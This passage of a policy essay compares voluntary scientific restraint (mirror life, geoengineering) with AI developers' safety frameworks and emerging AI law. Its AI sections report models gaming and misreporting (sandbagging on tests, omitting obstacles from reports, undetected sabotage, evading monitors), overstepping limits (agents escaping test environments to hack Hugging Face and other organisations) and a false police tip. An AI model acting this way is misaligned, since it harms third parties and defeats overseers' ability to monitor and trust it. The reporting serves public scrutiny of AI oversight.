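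The warning appeared in December 2024 with a technical report of 299 pages (AAI, 2025). Some of its 38 authors had long hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They asked that nobody create a mirror organism unless strong evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders not fund attempts. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, without restricting research on individual mirror molecules.

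These scientists gave up something they had wanted, which makes their warning more credible than a demand that others make a sacrifice. But they didn't give up very much, because chemists can make promising mirror drugs without a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, told BBC Science Focus in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Oehm has an interest here, having co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, but the distinction seems sound.

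Some scientists think the danger of mirror life is exaggerated. The biochemist David Perrin points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and argues that several common antibiotics should still work. *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, in Scientific American, quotes Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms, as saying that mirror bacteria would compete poorly against natural ones. Researchers can test some of these claims without making anything alive. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

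Funders have heeded the warning more than one might expect. In 2019 America's National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. By early 2026 several American funders had ruled out such work, and in July the government's new policy on dangerous research barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created", and that the British government has promised to work on reducing the risk. Britain's main public research funder has so far only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

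There is still no general moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, finds this disappointing because he thinks a promise not to pursue mirror life directly is a simple request. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which includes scientists from China, Europe, Africa and the United States, is preparing recommendations for governments.

Deciding how early to stop is hard. Evans and colleagues complain that the warning gave too little guidance about research that stops short of making a cell. They suggest several places to pause, including before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, which a mirror cell would need to build its own proteins. Fady would rather nobody made one, but he could accept it if it were never put into a cell. Others want to use it to manufacture drugs. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*,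 point out that scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would make mirror bacteria easier to create, so governments should listen to other people as well.

So far the rule has hardly been tested, because nobody is able to break it yet. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, still put the ability to create mirror life 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that $500 million to $1 billion might bring the date forward. That is a great deal for a university, but Anthropic spent as much on computing and infrastructure every five to nine days in the third quarter of 2026, so a refusal by public funders may not stop a rich company. John Glass, another of the 38, told Noema in *The Doomsday Organism* that he can imagine a drug company promising to keep its mirror organism safely contained. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*,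 a reply to Evans and colleagues in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that some people will break any system of rules, and that a single breach of this one could be enough to cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Iron in the sea and sulphur in the sky

A small company can afford to try cooling the planet, at least on a small scale. It can add iron to the ocean, which makes plankton bloom and absorb carbon dioxide, or release sulphate particles high in the atmosphere, where they reflect sunlight.

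In 2007 the American businessman Russ George planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell credits for the carbon it removed. His plan helped prompt the members of the London Convention and its Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea, to resolve in October 2008 that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent climate engineering that might harm wildlife, except for small-scale studies, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. Neither resolution is legally binding, and the United States isn't a member of the biodiversity treaty.

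George tried again in July 2012. He and a company owned by the Haida village of Old Massett spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in British Columbia. The villagers had voted to put up about C$2.5 million, hoping for more salmon and income from carbon credits. But the Haida Nation's president said the villagers would not have agreed if they had known about the possible harm or the international rules. The bloom covered as much as 10,000 square kilometres and was visible from space. The wider public learned of the project only when *The Guardian* reported it in October. Canadian officials searched the company's offices the following March but apparently never brought charges. Supporters credited the iron with large salmon runs in the next two years, though nobody could separate its effect from ordinary variation.

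Ten years later, another American, Luke Iseman, released two balloons from Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He told *MIT Technology Review* in December 2022 that it would be morally wrong not to act. Mexico said within weeks that it would ban such experiments, so Iseman's company, Make Sunsets, moved its launches to Nevada. The company sells "cooling credits" at about $10 a gram. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of its operations. The amounts released are tiny compared with the tens of millions of tonnes that industry emits each year. Like the messages from Crimea, the launches are worrying mainly because of what a better-equipped imitator could do.

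A group at Harvard, by contrast, appointed an independent committee to advise it. The group planned to test a balloon over Sweden in 2021, before releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody had consulted them. The committee recommended waiting, the company that ran the launch site cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing anything. Meanwhile, a start-up that had asked nobody carried on. When only conscientious people follow a voluntary rule, it can perversely stop the most careful experiment and leave less careful ones to continue.

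### When restraint lasted

| Case | Who agreed | Who could break the rule | Cost of restraint | Would a breach show? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 11 biologists, then most of the field | Many biology laboratories | Months of delay | When published | Work resumed under rules tied to grants |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | A few secure laboratories | A year's delay | When published | Work resumed; US funding ban in 2026 |
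| Embryo editing, 2015 | The organisers of a summit | Skilled gene editors with access to a fertility clinic | Fame and possible profit | Only if someone talked | Breach in 2018, prison, then new companies |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists, then some funders | Nobody yet | Very little | Perhaps, from purchases of materials | No known attempt; US funding ban in 2026 |
| Climate engineering, 2008 and 2010 | Governments | Anyone with a ship or balloon | Income from credits | Only if someone looked or the company advertised | Breaches in 2012 and from 2022 |

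Five famous cases suggest some conditions that help restraint last, but they can't prove that these conditions work. The cases differ in many ways at once, and they leave out researchers who quietly abandoned a dangerous idea and anyone who broke a rule without getting caught.

Voluntary rules held better when the people who controlled the money or equipment adopted them. American biologists in 1976 needed NIH funding, and Harvard's balloon needed a launch site. But He Jiankui found his own funding, and Make Sunsets had investors and customers who liked what it was doing. A single refusal doesn't stop people who can go elsewhere, as the organisers of Cosmic Call did when they reportedly couldn't use American transmitters. This is why Cuéllar and colleagues want as many funders as possible to rule out funding mirror bacteria.

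Voluntary rules also held better when following them required little sacrifice or was clearly temporary. Biologists in 1974 expected to get their experiments back, and most soon did. The flu researchers had promised to pause for only 60 days, which made the pause easier to join and then to extend a little at a time. George and Iseman, however, had credits to sell, so even a short wait meant lost income.

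A rule worked better when people could tell whether they were breaking it. The 1974 letter named two types of experiment, while the 2015 summit asked for a consensus that nobody knew how to measure, so a determined scientist could persuade himself that he had done enough. But clarity isn't sufficient, since He Jiankui knew that his colleagues would object. It might have helped more if the people he confided in had known whom to tell and been expected to tell them.

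Promises alone didn't last long. Of the two pauses that working laboratories could have broken, the first lasted about seven months and the second about a year. After the first, a public agency took over, setting rules and withdrawing grants if it chose to. After the second, the researchers went back to work in countries that allowed it, and the American government spent the next 13 years deciding what it would fund.

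## Whether voluntary rules hold: AI developers

AI developers have promised more than astronomers or biologists did, and in more detail, but they have far more to lose from restraint. Most of their promises concern testing models and reporting the results. A few committed a company to stop under certain conditions, and companies have since rewritten the best known of these.

### What the companies promised

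In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the next year. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The commitments did not require a company to withhold a model, whatever the tests found.

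Sixteen companies went further in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that said when a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that threshold. The signatories included xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the Chinese firm now called Z.ai, so all five of the largest American developers and at least one Chinese rival had promised to stop under some condition. But each company sets its own threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

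Anthropic and OpenAI had written their frameworks before Seoul. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said the company would pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from that December, graded risks from Low to Critical and said the company would stop developing any model whose risk was still Critical even with safeguards. Meta's framework, published just before the 2025 deadline, also said the company would stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce a critical risk. Google DeepMind's framework was more cautious. It said the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

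By March 2025 the research group METR, which tests AI models, had listed 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten of these were among the original 16 signatories. xAI had published only a draft. The company promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline in May, and published one in August.

### Audits and missing reports

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about each of their eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A low score doesn't prove that a company's security was poor, because it may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. But the public had to trust companies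 to keep this promise, which matters a great deal because nobody can recover stolen weights.

Two other groups have graded developers more broadly. SaferAI, a French non-profit, examines how well each company's framework identifies, measures and limits risks, and who is responsible for doing so. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban superintelligence, has a panel of independent experts grade companies on 35 indicators, including their plans for controlling very powerful AI and how openly they share information.

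| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| xAI | 18% | D |
| Z.ai | not rated | D |
| DeepSeek | not rated | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | D− |

No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI at least as capable as humans. The grades depend on what the graders think a good framework contains, and a company could keep all its promises and still score badly because it had promised little. SaferAI partly answered this objection in a later paper that applied 65 criteria to 12 frameworks. A company that adopted all the others' best practices would have scored 52 percent, so even the leaders could have improved a good deal without inventing new ones.

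Checking whether a company has kept a particular promise is harder. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. The framework called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and the watchdog said OpenAI hadn't put them in place. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. Both readings were possible, and only OpenAI could say which it had meant.

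Some AI developers have published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks later. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. In 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Pro without a separate report, although GPT-5.4 Thinking had one. These lapses probably did little harm by themselves, but a report is supposed to let outsiders object to a release, which is hard to do once the model is already out.

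### How the promises to stop changed

| Version | When the company would stop or delay | What would relax the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Its models outgrow its safety measures | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It can't provide the required safeguards or adequate temporary ones | A rival reaches the same danger point without equivalent safeguards |
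| Anthropic, February 2026 | It believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | A belief that it isn't leading |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A model's risk is still Critical after safeguards | Nothing specific to rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches Critical capability and OpenAI hasn't yet specified the safeguards it needs | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

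Anthropic's rules have always allowed exceptions based on what others do, but at first only in an unlikely emergency. Under the 2024 version, one careless competitor was enough for an exception. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created the danger, its own contribution would be small, which is the marginal risk argument again. It added that in such a case it would publicly acknowledge that the overall risk was unacceptable and press the American government to act.

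Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. That was the first model for which it activated its third level of safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The change narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with special access who set out to steal the model's weights. The original standard may have been unrealistic, but a rule offers limited protection if the company can amend it days before it applies.

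In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its 2023 policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it had hoped governments would turn the early voluntary rules into general ones, but they hadn't. It replaced the promise with separate accounts of what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do, and undertook to publish regular reports on its models' risks, some with outside review.

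The reports are a gain because they let outsiders see more of the company's reasoning. But the new condition for delay is much weaker than the old one. Only one developer can be ahead at a time, so if all five adopted the clause, it would bind at most one of them, provided they agreed on who was leading. Anthropic could instead have committed to stop if named rivals also stopped. That would have addressed the fear of pausing alone and still given the rivals a reason to hold back.

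OpenAI made a less obvious change. Under its 2023 framework, it could release a model only if the danger remaining after safeguards was graded Medium or lower, so it would have had to show that safeguards brought a Critical model down two grades. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI grades what the model could do without safeguards, and must conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it.

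OpenAI's clause about rivals has more conditions than Anthropic's did in 2024. Before relaxing a requirement, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and conclude that relaxing it won't meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. Under this clause, the least careful developer could still pull the others' standards down, though more slowly than without these conditions.

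### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for its most dangerous category, Critical, in the second half of 2026. In August it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber rating for a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same rating on 17 November.

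For a Critical model, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. According to OpenAI, these had to protect against criminals misusing the model and against the model attacking something on its own. The second had already happened that summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test.

The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. This was consistent with the framework if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then. Outsiders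 can't easily check, because OpenAI decides both when a model is Critical and when the specified safeguards are adequate.

According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI encrypted internal copies of the model, restricted access to them, and monitored every internal use in which the model could operate other software. The monitoring alerts people who can stop the work. Staff could use a new version as a coding agent only after it had passed tests of its behaviour and completed an initial period of restricted use. OpenAI also paused work that didn't comply until it did.

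For customers, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, made it more cautious with accounts that looked risky, and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to approved testers and defenders. In a test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures count only the model's own refusals, not requests blocked by the other filters around it. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to customers' use of the model. The Midas Project's complaint had asked for this kind of protection in February, but the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have done more to bring it about.

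The evidence that Astra behaves well is encouraging but limited. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of trials and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain more fully that the lack of failures in tests didn't establish that the model was reliable elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When instructed to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

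GPT-6.2 Astra was in some ways a step backwards. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews the safety report OpenAI published with it. The model was better at evading monitoring in some tests, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also easier to trick at first. OpenAI adjusted what the model would refuse, but Mowshowitz thinks this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI nevertheless described the protections as its "strongest safeguards yet". They may also interfere with some legitimate security research, according to an EconoTimes report linked in its article *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

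It was also the first model OpenAI released outside the company with a High rating for AI self-improvement. The framework defines this roughly as giving every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting this openly, but doubts that its precautions would be enough in the situations that matter most. OpenAI's own staff may already have had such a model, since the phrase "first externally released" doesn't rule that out.

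Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision and can delay a release. The passage on the ratings in the GPT-6.2 report says only that "we determined" them, not who recommended what or whether anyone disagreed. Everyone with the power to approve or stop the GPT-6.2 release worked for OpenAI or sat on its board.

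OpenAI let outsiders test GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) assesses whether the model could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio got access on 26 October, received near-final versions on 6 November, and delivered its report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found that an early version, with OpenAI's outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in getting around the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness probably never reached customers, but OpenAI fixed it because an outsider had time to find it. SecureBio had eighteen days, which is short but longer than the few days that some of OpenAI's testers had for earlier models, according to the *Financial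 Times* in 2025.

The UK AI Security Institute tested AI models' hacking ability on a simulated company network that it had built to be hard to break into, with no deliberately planted way in. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, so if they were independent, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate under those conditions is above about 78 percent.

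The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that customers would face, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, and that the network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, but because of these conditions it doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-defended company. The institute regards the result as a minimum, because the models may be capable of more than this test required.

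According to Thesis9, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-launch version, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The institute's results became public on 1 December, two weeks after the release. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. Those organisations, which nobody had consulted about the release, will have to pay for better defences.

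As far as its own documents can show, OpenAI therefore did most of what its framework required, and it also brought in outside testers. OpenAI hosts the model, so it can still withdraw it. But the testers only examined how dangerous the model was and how well the safeguards worked, and they had no vote on whether to release it.

### Two resignations

Only a company's staff can see much of the evidence about whether it takes its own rules seriously. Two Anthropic researchers made their doubts public in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned in September and, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, then estimated, speaking for himself, that the risk of extinction within ten years was above 10 percent, though he judged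 the company's current models to be low-risk. He hardly contradicted Coxon about the danger, but they differ on whether someone who believes this should stay at the company.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. Digital Market Reports (October 2026) says he called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied, according to the same article, that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The delays to Astra partly support this reply. Robinson's criticism still deserves weight, because the public relies mostly on the safety reports, and few people knew better how OpenAI produced them.

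Neither man's departure proves that his company broke a particular promise. People who resign may be unusually pessimistic, and people who stay may have grown used to the risk or want to keep their shares. An independent investigator with access to the companies' records could find out who was right, but no voluntary promise had provided for one.

### Models that developers held back

Developers have sometimes held models back, though always for a limited time. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce spam and false news. It released smaller versions first, then the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy, so withholding the model longer would have achieved little.

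Anthropic gave up more when it held back its first chatbot. The company finished training it in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the race began anyway, and Anthropic's product got much less public attention when it came out in March 2023. The decision was to Anthropic's credit, but its staff may have concluded that a company that holds back alone gives up a lot and changes little. In July 2025 OpenAI also delayed its gpt-oss models, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and published them the following month.

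Since then, developers have usually chosen to limit who can use a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It released a successor, Mythos 5, in June. OpenAI similarly gave GPT-5.5-Cyber first to people defending critical systems, as Hart reported in *OpenAI’s new security model is for ‘critical cyber defenders’ only*. Restricted access gives defenders a head start and lets the developer withdraw the model. It also burdens a company much less than a full halt, because the selected customers may pay and training can continue. But the developer decides who deserves protection first, and is unlikely to choose a hospital in a poor country.

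There is no known case of a frontier developer abandoning a finished model for good because it was too dangerous.

### Which promises held

AI developers have mostly kept their promises to test models, let some outsiders test them, and publish frameworks and reports. Journalists and rivals notice within days when a report is missing, and writing one costs very little compared with training a model. When developers fell short, they were usually late or argued that the promise didn't cover a particular model. Promises about security and what happens inside the company are harder to judge, since the public mainly learns of a failure when a model attacks someone else's computers or an employee resigns.

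The promises to stop have a worse record, even though no company has clearly broken one. Anthropic replaced its promise before the condition forced a pause, and OpenAI changed what its condition meant before it had a Critical model. The biologists of 1974 expected their pause to last months, and nobody was selling a product. A frontier developer that stops, by contrast, must keep paying for its chips while customers leave, and it can't know when it may start again. The companies' reasons for avoiding this were real, but they were foreseeable in 2023. If Anthropic thought then that it couldn't afford to stop alone, it should have said so before people relied on the promise.

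Developers kept the restraints that were short and left them with something to sell. The pause in some of Astra's training lasted two weeks, had the clear purpose of securing the training systems, and followed a break-in that OpenAI couldn't deny. A forecast of danger had less effect, and so did the Critical rating, which changed how OpenAI released the model and delayed it by some weeks.

If a developer promises in the future to stop at a threshold, it could make the promise more credible by giving up some control over it. It could let an outside body decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and agree to wait a year before any change to the threshold takes effect, so that it can't relax the rule for a model it has already trained. It could also put down a deposit of the kind Tan proposes. None of these measures would prevent a determined company from breaking its promise, but it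 would have to break it openly instead of publishing a new version of the rule.

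## What the law requires before anyone acts

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done, but not a statute. One law may require people to get permission before they act, while another only requires a report afterwards. Even a law with heavy fines can leave the decision to whoever wants to act.

### Article IX and messages to the stars

The closest thing to a law on METI is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article IX, a state must hold international consultations before it or its nationals do anything in outer space that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with other states' peaceful use of space. Gertz argues that this already forbids METI. Even the senders admit that a message carries some risk, and they have transmitted without any such consultations, so in his view they have broken the treaty and governments have chosen to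 ignore the violation.

Gertz concedes that the senders could argue that the treaty doesn't explicitly cover activities on the ground, where their antennas are. A court might not accept this, since the signal is meant to travel through space. Two other problems seem worse for his argument. Article IX mainly protects what other states do in space, such as operating satellites, and it isn't obvious that this includes the safety of people on Earth. It also requires only consultation, so a government could hear objections from every other country and still allow the message to be sent.

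Enforcement is weak too. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, scattering thousands of pieces of debris through orbits that other countries use. Gertz calls this a gross violation of the treaty, but China faced only condemnation. Private citizens would struggle to enforce Article IX in an American court. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty doesn't automatically become law that domestic courts can apply, and Congress has passed no legislation to give this one effect. Gertz therefore suggests that the agencies that license transmitters or manage telescopes should refuse to allow METI, which would leave the senders to sue. Senders generally need a radio licence already, but regulators issue these to stop users of the spectrum from interfering with each other, and don't consider whether extraterrestrials might receive the signal.

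In *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* (2020), the law professor Bilder writes that no binding international agreement specifically addresses messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI). He thinks the world doesn't need one yet, because contact is unlikely, most governments have little interest in it, and a treaty that few of them ratified might weaken the norms it was meant to strengthen. He would prefer a UN declaration, which states could later turn into law. A declaration is probably the most governments would agree to. Bilder also expects responsible professionals to follow the astronomers' protocols, but the adopted protocol covers only replies, so METI International could send its message to Luyten's Star without breaking it.

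### What Europe can do about a model

The law requires much more of AI developers than of astronomers. When a model reaches the European Union AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or the developer learns that it will, the developer has two weeks to tell the European Commission. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

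These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model itself, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong when a model is hosted, but they are of little use once its weights have been published.

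The Commission may soon have to decide whether the Act covers what happens inside a company before release. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests from the law.

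The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone puts it on the market. Without this exemption, a university would need compliance staff to run an experiment. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions", and a test in which agents break into a real company's computers has at least had effects outside the laboratory. The developers can answer that the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, whereas their agents were supposed to stay inside. That reading may be correct, but it would give a developer fewer duties when it loses control of a test than when it plans a test outside the laboratory.

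The exemption also ends once a model is on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for months when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so Anthropic could not plausibly call that an experiment on an unreleased model. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, purely internal use of models that a developer never sells is generally exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Judges can use recitals as guidance but aren't bound by them.

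### Three American states

Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| Law | In force | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
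| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents; outside audit every year from 2028 |

California's law applies to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, and it places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which few outsiders would otherwise hear about. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of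 2026, so fines this size will matter mainly for the publicity they bring.

A large developer also breaks California's law if it doesn't follow its own published framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which is an improvement. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic had made its February 2026 change under a framework covered by this law, it would have had to explain the change, but Anthropic explained it without that requirement.

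The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum comparison of the state laws with a June 2026 federal draft, notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape control. Nobody was hurt by the false tip in Philadelphia, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report it under California's law. The state laws also define a catastrophe as the result of a single incident, which in California must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This leaves out a model that helps thousands of criminals each do a small amount of harm.

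Illinois adds an independent audit. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditor can find out whether a company did what it said, but doesn't decide whether the company should have built the model.

Legislators have tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but the governor's amendments removed it. Even these bills would have let the developer decide first whether the risk was reasonable and face the consequences later.

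### Permission by request in Washington

No act of Congress requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit certain advanced models to federal agencies 30 days before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) emphasizes that this review is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences or permits. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

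So the government can stop a model without a licensing law, and a developer that knows this may not feel free to ignore a request. But outsiders can't tell what a model has to pass. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. The public can't hold officials to a standard it has never seen. A regulator may have good reasons to keep the details of a bioweapons test secret, but it has much less reason to conceal how it decides.

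The administration has also made a nonbinding agreement with frontier developers. On 3 December, its AI task force and the companies' leaders set deadlines for four of the agreement's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January. That would put auditors in place a year before Illinois requires them, but a company would not break the law by missing a deadline.

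### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would give the government formal power to block dangerous models. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
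|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Must a developer get approval before release? | No | Yes | No, but it must meet government standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

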